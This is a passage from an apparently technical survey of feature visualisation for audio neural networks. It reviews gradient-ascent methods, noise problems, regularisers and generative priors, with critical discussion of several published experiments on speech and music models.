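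Choosing a time step for the target therefore no longer determines where the sound will appear. The optimiser can put a useful sound anywhere, or change the context so that attention gives more weight to a sound already there. If a unit responds to a vowel only after an "s", the synthesised clip should contain both, and the listener can't tell which is the feature and which is context. One way to find out is to silence short stretches of the finished clip one at a time and see when the activation drops.

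### The 2021 experiment on wav2vec 2.0

*Rough experiments in feature audiation*, a July 2021 blog post, kept the sound near the chosen moment by encouraging silence everywhere else. Its author, identified only as Noah on the site's home page, used the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, which has 12 transformer layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The post mentions 53,000 hours of training speech, but Baevski and colleagues trained their model of this size on 960 hours and used the larger collection for a bigger network.

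The author drew Fourier coefficients for the whole clip from a normal distribution, applied 1/f scaling and converted them to a waveform. The program then shifted the waveform slightly in time and added a little random noise to every sample. The author found that, as with images, adjusting the coefficients worked better than adjusting the samples directly, and that the random shifts and noise also helped.

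To study a single unit, the author raised its activation at one time step while discouraging the activations of its neighbours. The post explains this target in words. If "neighbours" means the other units in the same vector, one possible formula is

h_tk(x) − λ · Σ_{j≠k} h_tj(x) − μ · Σₙ xₙ²

where the last sum covers the samples away from the chosen moment, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. Without the middle term, the search could settle on a sound that activates most of the layer. With it, the result shows what activates this unit more than the others, which isn't quite the same as what activates it most. The demand for silence also has a cost. If a unit in a late layer needs a whole word before it responds, a search confined to a brief moment can't show that.

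The sounds for units in the early transformer layers were "faintly speech-like", and the author suggested they might represent phonemes or aspects of phonemes. The author also includes samples from the second half of the transformer but doesn't interpret them. Maximising a channel over the whole clip produced chaotic sounds with some repeating features, and the author found their human quality eerie or comical.

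The post reports no listening test or other formal evaluation. The author knew the network had learned only from speech, and someone who expects a voice can easily hear one in modulated noise. Running the same steps on a copy of the network with random weights would have shown how much of the resemblance to speech came from the procedure. The experiment shows that gradient ascent on a speech transformer can give structured sounds, but it is weak evidence about what any particular unit detects. The author listed as next steps finding recorded examples for each unit, generating several different sounds per target, and trying to produce complete words.

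### Units that respond to several things

A unit can have more than one meaning. One unit in the image classifier studied in *Feature Visualization* responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual explanation, superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so several features have to share each unit.

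When a unit responds to more than one kind of sound, a single optimised sound can misrepresent it in two ways. Suppose a unit responds to a hiss and to a slamming door, and let p and q be their amounts in the optimised sound, with p² + q² = 1 to limit the loudness. If the activation equals the larger of p and q, a search that starts with slightly more hiss ends with pure hiss and no sign of the door. If the activation is p + q, it is highest when p = q ≈ 0.71, so the search produces a hiss and a slam at the same moment, a combination that may never have occurred in training. A listener might mistake this blend for one unfamiliar noise. Blends are probably a bigger problem for sound than for pictures, because sounds add together.

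The evidence for mixed units is less clear in speech models than in the cats and cars example. In the 2024 post *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, Sadov examined units halfway through the encoder of Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model. One unit responded most strongly to "j" and less strongly to "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr". Sadov points out that these sounds resemble one another, so the weaker activations could just reflect lower confidence that the sound was a "j". He was more impressed that negative activations often came just before and just after a strong positive one.

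That pattern may have a simpler cause. The activations come from just after a function called GELU, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values near zero. Its lowest value, about −0.17, occurs at an input of about −0.75. If a unit's input rises from −3 to 3 and falls back, the output passes through −0.17 once on the way up and once on the way down, even if the unit detects only one thing. GELU can also hinder gradient ascent, because its slope is almost zero for strongly negative inputs. Maximising the input to GELU is therefore safer than maximising its output.

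### Directions and sparse autoencoders

Some vectors in a transformer have no obvious units. Sadov explains that each layer uses matrix multiplications to read from and write to the residual stream, the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs. Rotating this vector, together with every matrix that uses it, would leave the model's output unchanged. Its individual coordinates therefore need not be meaningful, although training sometimes makes them so. If the 2021 experiment maximised coordinates of the layers' output vectors, as its description suggests, many of its targets may have been arbitrary mixtures.

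Maximising a direction avoids the dependence on coordinates, but the researcher still has to choose the direction. *Feature Visualization* found that random directions were often interpretable, though less often than single units, and that adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produced a black and white mosaic. For sound, a researcher could subtract the average activations for ordinary speech from those for whispering, then synthesise a sound that maximises activation along the difference.

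Sparse autoencoders provide a whole set of candidate directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Aparin and colleagues write it as

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The remaining numbers give the strengths of the active features. The second line adds up the corresponding directions to produce ĥ, an approximation of h.

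To maximise feature j, the researcher attaches the encoder to the chosen layer, keeps all weights fixed and uses

f_j(x) = σ(w_j · h_t(x) + b_j)

where w_j is row j of W_enc. Apart from σ, this is the direction target with v = w_j, and the gradient passes back through the audio model in the same way.

The function σ can stop the search from starting, because a feature that σ sets to zero has no gradient. Aparin and colleagues use a version that keeps about 50 features per time step, out of eight times as many features as the layer has dimensions. For a layer with 768 dimensions, that is 50 out of 6,144. If all features were equally likely to be active, any given feature would be active in the starting noise less than 1% of the time. Maximising w_j · h_t(x) + b_j, without σ, solves this. The researcher should then restore σ and check that the finished sound activates the feature.

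Such a feature can still mix several sounds. Sadov's small autoencoder for Whisper tiny had only 200 features, many of which combined similar phonemes. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (2026), report that speech encoders spread their evidence over broader, more mixed sets of features than an encoder trained to match sounds with text.

A brief search of the web and of papers since 2024 found no one who had synthesised inputs for sparse autoencoder features in an audio model, though a longer search might find an example. In the closest work, *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Paek, Zang and colleagues edited existing recordings. They trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed vectors inside audio codecs, networks that compress sound and restore it. They then trained linear classifiers to predict pitch,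 loudness and brightness from the features. To raise the pitch of a recording towards a particular note, they added that note's classifier weights to the features and converted the result back into sound.

The classifiers were right 75 to 87% of the time for pitch, which had 66 classes, but only 17 to 46% of the time for brightness, which had just 20. In Paek and colleagues' example, a recording of a chord, strengthening an edit changed the intended property and left the others largely intact. They didn't need gradient ascent because a codec has a decoder that turns its vectors into sound. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 have no such decoder. The edits combine many features, so a listener doesn't hear any one of them alone.

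### Several sounds for one target

Producing several sounds for each target makes it more likely that we will find a second kind of sound that activates it. The simplest way is to start from different random noise, but on images most starts lead to much the same result. Another option is to start from different recordings that activate the unit, although *Feature Visualization* reports limited success with this on images.

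*Feature Visualization* instead optimises several images together and penalises them for being alike. For N sounds, the combined target is

Σᵢ a(xᵢ) − λ · Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} cos(Gᵢ, Gⱼ)

Here a(xᵢ) is the activation for sound i, and Gᵢ is a table of the correlations between the channels of a layer, like the one Chorowski and colleagues used for speech textures. The cosine is 1 when two tables are proportional and falls as they become less alike. In one case, a unit looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads when judged from a single image. The diverse set included images without eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mainly to fur texture.

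For sound, the penalty should compare correlations averaged over time rather than raw waveforms. Flipping the sign of every sample is inaudible, but it gives a cosine of −1 between the two waveforms, the greatest possible difference. A short delay can also make two copies of a sound look unrelated. Time-averaged correlations are much less sensitive to both changes, so the optimiser can't reduce the penalty much by making them.

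If λ is too large, the penalty creates differences that have nothing to do with the unit. *Feature Visualization* mentions unrelated eyes appearing in some pictures, and in audio the equivalent might be a stray click or an added hum. Removing the suspicious part and measuring the activation again would show whether it matters. Even real differences need interpreting. An "s" from two speakers may only show that the unit responds to "s" regardless of the speaker, whereas an "s" and a slamming door would suggest that it represents two separate features.

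## Why plain gradient ascent produces noise, and the hand-made constraints against it

Without a constraint, gradient ascent usually raises the activation by adding noise. A network adds up small contributions from thousands of numbers, so changes too small to sound like anything can have a large total effect. Researchers have tried to prevent this with hand-designed penalties and random changes, but each also discourages some real sounds.

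### How tiny changes add up

Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of one second of sound at 16,000 samples a second. Each of its 16,000 weights is either 0.1 or −0.1, in no particular order. Now move every sample by 0.001, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The activation rises by

16,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 1.6

If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only

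√16,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.013

The coordinated change is therefore about 126 times as effective as a random one of the same size. It even has more effect than a recording that is a hundred times larger, with a typical sample value of 0.1, but unrelated to the weights. Such a recording changes the activation by only about 1.3 in either direction. The gradient points in the direction of the coordinated change, so the optimiser finds it in the first step, and a listener would hear it as a faint hiss.

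Hiss is the correct result for this unit because its weights are random, but gradient ascent can also produce hiss when a unit detects something real. Suppose the weights also contain a 440 Hz tone with an amplitude of 0.02, a fifth of the size of the random part. A recording of that tone with an amplitude of 0.1, in step with the weights, gives an activation of about 16. Unrelated sounds with the same energy typically give about 0.9, positive or negative, so the unit detects the tone very well in recordings. But gradient ascent produces a scaled copy of all the weights, and only about 2% of its energy belongs to the tone, so a listener hears hiss with at most a faint whistle.

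Training does little to remove the random part of such weights, because that part hardly affects the response to recordings. Deep networks are often close to linear over changes this small, so the same thing can happen in them.

It is also the usual explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered in a small way that changes a network's output but that a person may not notice. *Feature Visualization* describes the noise in optimised images as closely related to adversarial examples. Soomro and colleagues describe the difference between their starting and optimised inputs as additive "noise". Herrmann notes that networks are especially susceptible without adversarial training, which includes such altered inputs in the training data.

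According to *Feature Visualization*, a second source of noise is the network's strided convolutions and pooling, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, although the paper's explanation of the noise is admittedly incomplete. In audio, such a pattern can add a pitch, like the 50 Hz buzz that the overall stride of wav2vec 2.0 may cause. That network's second block combines three inputs at a time and moves along by two, so every other input contributes to two outputs and the rest to one. If the target is a channel's average over time, the gradient therefore tends to be stronger at every other input, or 1,600 times a second. The next three blocks do the same at 800, 400 and 200 times a second. All of these are multiples of 200 Hz, roughly the pitch of a woman's voice, so a buzz at that pitch in a sound optimised for a speech model could come from the strides. This is an inference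 from the layer sizes, and the comparison with random weights described earlier would test it.

Some of the noise may also be informative. HfG Karlsruhe's *artificial ear* project, which generated clips for musical genres, warned that the results might not sound like music, because the network defines genres by very specific patterns that people may not recognise. A constraint that makes every result sound natural would hide such patterns.

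### The first attempts on sound

In *Audio Deepdream* (2016), Ardila, Resnick and colleagues at Google Brain made one of the earliest attempts at feature visualisation for audio. Adam Roberts was a co-author, so this is probably the work that Chorowski and colleagues attribute to Roberts and colleagues. Ardila and colleagues trained a network of six convolutional layers on the raw waveforms of 30-second music clips, sampled 16,000 times a second. For each clip, the network had to predict a vector of 100 numbers computed from people's listening histories. Songs that the same people play have similar vectors. A vector's length was related to the song's popularity, so the researchers rescaled every vector to length 1.

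On clips kept out of training, the network's predictions accounted for 23% of the variation (R² = 0.23). That is modest, but who listens to a song also depends on factors outside the sound, such as the artist's fame. The first layer had 192 filters, each 50 milliseconds long and applied every 10 milliseconds. Most had become sensitive to a particular frequency, but their shapes still contained a lot of noise. Ardila and colleagues concluded that sounds generated through these filters would always be noisy.

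The chain rule shows why. If w_k is filter k and g_tk is the gradient of the target with respect to that filter's output at step t, one step of gradient ascent changes sample n by

Δx(n) = ε · Σₜ Σₖ g_tk · w_k(n − 160t)

Here, 10 milliseconds of audio contains 160 samples. Each gradient ascent step can only add shifted and scaled copies of the 192 filters, including their noise, whatever the target in the deeper layers.

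The search started from noise or silence and maximised, for example, the average output of the last layer. Ardila and colleagues divided the gradient by its largest value before each step and tried two penalties on the first layer's output, h:

λ · Σₜ Σₖ |h_tk|

μ · Σₜ Σₖ (h_t+1,k − h_tk)²

The sparsity penalty, with strength λ, favours sounds that activate few filters. It should suppress hiss, which activates nearly all of them, but it should also suppress rain, cymbals and "s" sounds, which do the same. The continuity penalty, with strength μ, favours sounds that change little from one time step to the next, so it discourages drum hits and the starts of notes.

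The continuity penalty may also favour certain pitches. A 400 Hz tone completes exactly four cycles in each 10-millisecond step, so each filter gives the same output every time. A 440 Hz tone completes 4.4 cycles, so the outputs differ even though the sound is just as steady. Unless pooling removes these differences, the penalty pushes the search towards multiples of 100 Hz.

Ardila and colleagues described the output as "not musical" but not purely noise. Their two-page abstract doesn't compare results with and without the penalties, so it gives no evidence that either one helped.

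Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, optimised spectrograms for a network that predicts letters from speech. As targets, they took the most active unit in each layer during a stretch of speech in which the network had predicted the letter "a". Each prediction depends on 206 time steps of 128 mel bands, so the search adjusted 26,368 values. It started from small random values and ran for 250 steps. To discourage unnatural, noisy results, they penalised the sum of the absolute values and the sum of their squares, each with a strength of 0.001.

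The results for the first two layers made sense as features of a spectrogram. The first-layer unit, for example, responded to energy moving towards higher frequencies. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because a first-layer unit is essentially a weighted sum of its inputs and the search only has to copy its weights. The results for the eighth layer and the output layer didn't look like spectrograms, and Krug and Stober couldn't identify any feature in them.

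They concluded that the network hadn't learned a single abstract representation for each letter. That is plausible, since the "a" in "cat" sounds different from the "a" in "cake". But the experiment can't rule out weak penalties as the sole cause of the failure. Optimising for a speech sound instead of a letter would have been a fairer test.

The optimised input for the output unit was zero at its beginning and end, which they took as a sign that the network wasn't using its full capacity. The penalty on absolute values may be partly responsible. It pulls every value towards zero with a constant slope of 0.001, so a value stays near zero unless the activation changes with it at a steeper rate. The zeros may therefore only mean that those time steps had a small effect on the activation.

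Krug and Stober considered a stronger constraint, such as a generative network that keeps the result realistic, but argued that it would favour resemblance to the data over insight into the model. Instead, they averaged stretches of recorded speech that the network had labelled with the same letter, after lining them up, and subtracted the average for all letters. To line them up, they computed how the letter's score depended on each input value and centred each stretch on the point where an increase would lower the score most.

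The average for "a" had energy around 700 and 2,700 Hz, as expected for a vowel, and the average for "t" had a short burst across all frequencies. Without the alignment, no letter-specific patterns were visible. Krug and Stober acknowledge that these averages show what accompanies a letter, and that the network may not use all of it. They examined only spectrograms but planned to produce sound examples, which they wrote would be far more intuitive.

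*Immersions*, the music system with the constant-Q front end, used more constraints. Herrmann trained one network on about 40 hours of house music and another on 200 hours of classical piano, using contrastive predictive coding. In this method, one part of the network turns each moment of a clip into a vector, a second part summarises the vectors so far, and the network learns to distinguish the clip's true later vectors from those of other clips. Herrmann points out that this training does little to make the network represent high-frequency noise, because such noise doesn't help to predict what comes later.

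The networks learned different things from different music. To test them, Herrmann trained a simple classifier on their summaries to name the composer of a piano clip. It was correct 77% of the time with the piano network and 25% with the house network.

The optimised clips last about four seconds, which is convenient for looping them in live performances. Herrmann wanted to prevent optima that people can't perceive, and used five regularisers to make the search harder:

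- shifting the clip in time
- small changes of pitch
- masking random regions of the spectrogram
- adding noise to the gradient
- removing noise from the clip

His poster also lists penalties on noise and on the network's total activity. He published examples but no comparison of the regularisers, so we can't tell how much each one helped. The search could also start from a drum loop, in which case drums in the result are weak evidence of what the network responds to.

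In the most systematic test, *Deep Dream for Sound Synthesis*, Bisig and Wegner (2023) trained small convolutional networks on raw waveforms of everyday sounds, musical instruments or Mandarin speech. They then generated sounds for every channel of every layer, starting from white noise. Channels in the first layer always gave strongly pitched sounds with little noise, those in the second gave short bursts, and deeper layers gave more complex but noisier results.

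Bisig and Wegner were surprised and somewhat disappointed that changing the training data made only a slight difference to the sounds, and that none clearly resembled the training recordings. This suggests that the sounds came mostly from the architecture and the search procedure. But their networks had fewer than half a million weights, so the finding may not apply to large models.

### Penalties on size and roughness

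*Feature Visualization* orders constraints by strength. Optimising with no constraints produces an adversarial example, while optimising with the strongest ones amounts to searching a dataset. Hand-made constraints fall between these extremes, adding few sounds of their own but often leaving some noise.

The simplest constraint is a penalty on the size of the input. On a waveform, it discourages loudness but doesn't favour speech over hiss with the same energy. On a spectrogram, its effect depends on what zero represents. Krug and Stober shifted and rescaled their spectrograms so that the average was zero, so their penalties pulled the input towards the average level of speech and discouraged silence as well as loud sounds.

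Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring values. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) gives it as an example of a penalty that makes an optimised image smoother. On a waveform, the squared version of the penalty multiplies the energy at frequency f by

4 · sin²(πf / f_s)

where f_s is the sampling rate. At 16,000 samples a second, it penalises a 6,000 Hz tone about 2,200 times as much as a 100 Hz tone with the same amplitude. *Feature Visualization* warns that such penalties discourage the edges in a picture along with the noise. In speech they would discourage an "s" even more than a hum.

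On a spectrogram, the penalty should have separate strengths for time and frequency. A whistle that fills one mel band for 100 time steps has about 200 large differences between neighbouring bands but only two between time steps. A click that fills 80 bands for a single time step has 160 differences between time steps and at most two between bands. Penalising frequency differences alone would therefore remove the whistle and leave the click, and penalising time differences alone would do the reverse.

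Researchers have also used these constraints on other signals that people can't easily read by eye. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) combined random shifts with total variation and a penalty on absolute values for a network trained on brain recordings. *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series* (2024) describes random scaling and a penalty on high-frequency noise for one-dimensional data in general.

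Another approach is to filter the sound after each step. Bisig and Wegner removed frequencies above 12,000 Hz and considered this crucial for reducing noise in the deeper layers. Their measurements only partly support this. When they varied the cut-off, brightness followed it closely, but noisiness, measured by how evenly the energy was spread over the spectrum, changed only slightly. A low-pass filter makes hiss duller, but the remaining sound can still be hiss. Smoothing the gradient had no audible effect.

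Fel and colleagues use a stricter constraint, fixing the magnitude at every frequency. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses their method to visualise the neurons that contribute to an image classifier's prediction. Applied to sound, the method would have the drawbacks described earlier.

### Shifts in time and in pitch

The program can also constrain the search without a penalty, by making a small random change to the sound at each step before passing it to the network. The search then favours sounds that still activate the unit after the change.

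The tone detector from the beginning of this section shows why shifting in time can help. Suppose the program shifts the waveform by up to eight samples in either direction, which gives 17 possible positions. On average, the search then follows the average of 17 shifted copies of the weights. The random part mostly cancels, and its energy falls to a seventeenth. A cycle of the 440 Hz tone lasts about 36 samples, so the shifted copies of the tone still largely agree and it keeps 68% of its amplitude. The tone's share of the energy in the result rises from 2% to about 14%.

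A 4,000 Hz tone's share would shrink much more, from 2% to about 0.1%, because its cycle lasts only four samples and the shifted copies cancel almost completely. If a unit depends on the exact phase of a high frequency, random shifts remove what it detects along with the noise.

A mel front end discards phase, and each of its windows covers hundreds of samples, so shifts this small have very little effect. Shifts need to be about as long as the step between windows, which is 160 samples for Whisper. *Feature Visualization* shifted images by up to 16 pixels, but that number can't simply be reused for audio. Sixteen samples of a Whisper waveform last one millisecond, while 16 columns of its spectrogram last 160 milliseconds, longer than many consonants.

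Experiments with time shifts in audio have had mixed results. The shifts helped in the 2021 experiment on wav2vec 2.0, but Bisig and Wegner found that large shifts made the sounds considerably brighter and noisier. This may be because they maximised a channel's activity over the whole clip, which doesn't depend much on where a sound occurs, so shifting did little to favour robust patterns. They also shifted the waveform after each step, so successive steps may have built up patterns that didn't line up.

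Shifting a sound in time mostly preserves its identity. But if the target is a unit at a fixed time step, a large shift moves the sound outside that unit's receptive field unless the program shifts the target too.

Shifting the pitch may turn one sound into another. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) reports neurons in a general-purpose audio model whose responses reflected musical pitch and attributes of speech. Suppose a unit responds only to the A at 440 Hz. Random shifts of up to a semitone will often move a pure 440 Hz tone off that note. The search may then settle on a cluster of neighbouring notes, one of which lands on 440 Hz whatever the shift. The listener would hear dissonance and might not realise that the unit detects a single note.

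For other units, a small pitch shift is reasonable. A shift of one semitone changes every frequency by about 6%, which is less than the typical difference between men's and women's voices, and it doesn't change which word is heard. If searches with and without pitch shifts gave very different results, that would suggest that the unit depends on absolute pitch.

Pitch can also change by accident. The image recipe in *Feature Visualization* scales each picture by up to 5% in either direction. Stretching a waveform by 5% slows it and lowers its pitch by 0.8 of a semitone. The recipe also rotates pictures by up to five degrees, which makes no sense on a spectrogram. With one column every 10 milliseconds, a five-degree rotation turns a held note into one that glides by almost nine mel bands a second.

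### Random masks and added noise

Masking random regions of a spectrogram, which should discourage results that depend on a few cells, doesn't help when the unit is linear. If the program sets each value to zero with a probability of 10%, the average activation for every input is 90% of its original value, so the best direction stays the same. Adding random noise to the input doesn't change a linear unit's average activation at all. Neither method would remove the hiss from the tone detector.

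Both can help with nonlinear units. If an activation peak is so narrow that a slightly different sound would miss it, random changes to the sound lower the average activation, whereas a broad peak keeps most of its height. The search therefore tends towards broad peaks. It also tends to disfavour brief or narrowband sounds, because a mask can delete an entire click but only part of a long vowel.

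Adding noise to the gradient may carry the search past small local peaks, but it leaves some of that noise in the clip, which may be one reason Herrmann also removes noise from the clip. Any noise remover depends on an assumption about what noise is, and most would weaken noise-like sounds such as rain, breath and applause. A penalty on the network's total activity, as on his poster, favours sounds that activate the target and little else. It would discourage a feature that always occurs with others, such as the emotion in a voice.

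### Penalties based on human hearing

None of these constraints accounts for what people can hear. A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking (unrelated to the random masks above). *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes the loud sound as creating a threshold across those frequencies, below which people effectively can't hear other signals. Formats such as MP3 save space by discarding sounds below this threshold.

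Research on adversarial audio uses the threshold to keep changes inaudible. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), for example, penalises the parts of a change that rise above it. Feature visualisation needs the opposite, since a listener should be able to hear whatever activates the unit. One possible penalty is

R(x) = Σ |X(m, k)|², summed over all cells below the masking threshold

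where X(m, k) is the short-time Fourier transform of the current sound. It would discourage the optimiser from using components that the louder parts of the clip hide. A brief search found masking penalties only in work on adversarial audio and none in feature visualisation, so this proposal is untested.

The penalty would probably have limited benefit. If a clip contains only hiss, no other sound masks it, so the penalty would not remove it. The penalty would be more useful when the search starts from a recording, which can mask many small additions. The program would also have to recompute the masking threshold as the sound changes, whereas the adversarial methods can compute it once from a fixed recording. The threshold is only an estimate, too. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people could still detect sounds designed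 to stay below it, so the penalty might remove details that some listeners can hear.

A researcher can check for inaudible components without adding a penalty by compressing the finished sound as a high-bit-rate MP3, which changes it mostly in ways that people can't hear. If the activation then drops sharply, the unit was responding at least partly to something inaudible, so a listener's description of the sound isn't a reliable description of the feature.

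## Constraining the search with generative models of sound

Hand-made constraints describe realistic sound crudely, through properties such as loudness or smoothness. A generative model learns a much fuller description from recordings, and a researcher can restrict the search to sounds the model can produce. The results tend to resemble speech or music instead of hiss. But the model also adds content of its own, which a listener may mistake for the feature.

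### Searching over a latent code

A generative model contains a function g, called a decoder or generator, that turns a list of numbers, the latent code z, into a sound or a spectrogram. The researcher keeps the weights of g and of the network under study fixed, and adjusts z:

z* = arg max [ a(g(z)) + λ · log p(z) ]

Here p(z) is the probability density of the code under the distribution that g was built for, and λ sets how much this term counts. The gradient passes through the network to the sound, as before, and then through g to the code:

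∂a/∂z = J_gᵀ · ∂a/∂x

J_g is the matrix of derivatives of every output value of g with respect to every number in the code. If the codes come from a standard normal distribution, log p(z) equals −‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, so the second term pulls the code towards zero. The older penalty on the size of a picture has the same form, and Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a Gaussian prior over the picture. Applied to a code, the penalty favours sounds that are likely under the generative model, rather than quiet ones.

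In the tone detector example from the previous section, the change of variable can remove most of the noise. A 440 Hz tone made up 2% of the energy in the detector's 16,000 weights, and the rest was random. Suppose g can produce only mixtures of 128 unrelated sounds of equal energy, one of which is that tone. The search can then match only the part of the weights that mixtures of these sounds can reproduce. The result keeps all of the tone but, on average, only 128/16,000 = 0.8% of the random part's energy. The tone's share of the energy rises from 2% to more than 70%, so a listener would hear a clear whistle.

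If none of the 128 sounds resembles the tone, the search still returns whatever mixture happens to match the random part of the weights, and the listener hears plausible sounds unrelated to what the unit detects. A decoder trained on speech has this problem with a unit that detects breaking glass. To test for it, a researcher can take a recording that strongly activates the unit, compress it to a code, decode it and measure the activation. If the activation has fallen sharply, the decoder can't reproduce the feature and the search has little chance of finding it.

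The probability term also uses the probability of the code as a substitute for the probability of the sound, which nobody can compute directly for real recordings. The substitute is good only if g stretches distances by about the same amount everywhere. Where g spreads similar codes over very different sounds, each of those sounds is rarer than the probability of its code would indicate.

### A decoder for spoken commands

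Soomro and colleagues compared searches with and without a decoder on their recogniser of 35 spoken commands. They trained the recogniser on Speech Commands, a public collection of 105,829 recordings by 2,618 speakers, and the recogniser labelled 82.75% of the test recordings correctly. They also trained an autoencoder on the same collection. An autoencoder compresses a mel spectrogram to a code and then rebuilds the spectrogram from it, and they used the decoder, the half that does the rebuilding, as g. They mention no penalty on the code, so the decoder alone had to keep the results realistic.

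For each command, they ran 10,000 searches from random spectrograms without the decoder and 10,000 from random codes with it. They then gave the results to a second classifier with the same design and training settings.

| Measure | Without decoder | With decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier under study gives the target command | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Second classifier gives the target command | 7.6% | 67.5% |
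| Commands rated above 1.5 out of 5 for clarity, starting from noise | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| Average clarity, starting from real speech | 3.58 | 2.97 |

Guessing among 35 commands would be right 2.9% of the time, so the second classifier recognised very little in the results made without the decoder. If a pattern works on one network but not on another of the same design, it probably depends on accidental details of the first network's weights. With the decoder, the second classifier agreed about two-thirds of the time. This is fairly close to the roughly 83% it would probably score on real recordings if it was as accurate as the first. For most commands, it agreed on between 12% and 92% of the results. Searches for "up", "tree" and "go" tended to produce other commands.

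Soomro and colleagues also report that the decoder helped the search reach higher activations. The unrestricted search could in principle find every spectrogram that the decoder can make, so it must have got stuck at poorer local maxima or run out of steps.

For the listening test, they turned successful results into sound with WaveNet and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate how clear and audible each clip was. A score of one meant completely unclear speech, and raters were supposed to give two or more to clips with audible speech. Five people rated each clip. The paper reports 650 clips and 3,150 ratings, but five ratings per clip would make 3,250. The design, with six groups of three clips per command, would give 630 clips, which fits the 3,150 ratings.

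Clips that started from noise scored higher with the decoder, except for the longer commands "backward" and "forward". But the scores are low, as an average of 1.5 is halfway between no speech and poor speech. The raters also saw the name of the command before they scored the clip, and people hear a word in a noisy recording much more easily when they already know it. The test therefore doesn't show that anyone would have recognised the commands without being told them.

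When the search started from recorded speech, the ranking reversed, and the average rating was 3.58 without the decoder and 2.97 with it. Soomro and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which smooths the spectrogram while compressing and rebuilding it. Without the decoder, the search makes scattered changes to a recording that otherwise stays intact, so the raters were mostly judging the original speaker. The higher score is therefore weak evidence about feature visualisation, but the gap roughly indicates how much quality the autoencoder loses.

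They also tried to find out why their recogniser misclassified some recordings. They adjusted the codes of test recordings to strengthen the correct command, and plotted the codes before and after in two dimensions. Codes from the same speaker moved apart and codes for the same command moved in the same direction, which they took as strong evidence that differences between speakers had caused many of the errors. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a search for the same command will tend to move codes in the same direction whatever caused the errors.

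### A GAN for singing

*GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, by Mishra, Stoller and colleagues, describes a similar search on the singing detector, which estimates whether someone is singing in the middle of a 1.6-second excerpt. The search used a generative adversarial network (GAN) as its prior. A GAN trains two networks together: a generator learns to turn random codes into examples that a second network will classify as real, while the second network learns to tell them from real ones. Mishra and colleagues trained their GAN on pop songs from a different collection than the one used to train the detector. Its generator turns a code of 128 numbers into a mel spectrogram of 115 time steps and 80 bands, or 9,200 values. The same generator can be used for any unit, and for any other classifier with the same input, without further training.

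They first maximised the predicted probability of singing, but it reached 0 or 1 after a few steps and the search stalled. The detector computes the probability p from a score a with a sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

The slope of this function is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at a score of 0 to 0.0025 at a score of 6, where p is 99.75%. They therefore maximised the score instead of p.

The search needs a step size, a weight λ and a number of steps. Mishra and colleagues tried three values of each, or 27 settings, with 50 random codes per setting. Listening to all 1,350 results would have been slow, so they chose among the settings with a distance between the scores of the synthesised examples and those of the 50 training excerpts that activated the detector most:

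D = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

Here μ_r and s_r are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the recorded excerpts, and μ_g and s_g are those for the generated excerpts. The idea is that very high scores usually indicate unrealistic examples, low scores indicate a failed search, and a spread similar to that of the recorded excerpts indicates enough variety.

| Setting | Step size | λ | Steps | D |
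|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 1.654 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 500 | 35.880 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,557.733 |

In the worst setting, scores rose as high as 78, and the spectrograms were nearly empty apart from peaks about ten times stronger than any in real music. In the best setting, the four examples shown in the paper scored between about 3 and 6. Both settings used the same GAN, so using a generator doesn't guarantee realistic results.

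The reason is probably how far the search could move the code. The optimiser, Adam, changes each number by at most about the step size at every step. Each entry of the code could therefore move by a total of about 1 in the best setting, 5 in the median one and 100 in the worst, whereas most entries of an ordinary code lie between −2 and 2. The probability term did little to limit this movement. An ordinary code has a length of about 11, but with λ = 0.001, a code of length 380 would lose only 0.0005 × 380² ≈ 72 points, less than the 78 the search could gain. Stopping early seems to have done more than the probability term to keep the results realistic.

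A search that stops early leaves much of the starting clip in place, so the instruments in the result may come from the random starting code. Mishra and colleagues dealt with this by both maximising and minimising the score, starting from the same code. The maximised spectrograms had more harmonics, less energy below the range of the voice and fewer drum hits than the minimised ones. This comparison is better evidence than a maximised clip alone because the content shared by both results cancels out.

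The distance D takes into account only the detector's score, so unrealistic noise with a score of 6 could do as well as a real singer. The paper says that initial listening tests confirmed what the spectrograms showed, but it doesn't give the number of listeners or any scores. The authors planned a larger study, in which people would hear the examples and then predict how the detector would respond to new music. That would have been a much better test of whether the sounds explain the detector's behaviour.

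A personal blog by shinshoji01, in *Results*, has clips from a GAN search on speech emotion classifiers, some of which take waveforms and others mel spectrograms. It has no listening test either. All three projects maximised the output for a class, and a brief search found no one who used a generative model to study a hidden unit of an audio network.

### Diffusion models

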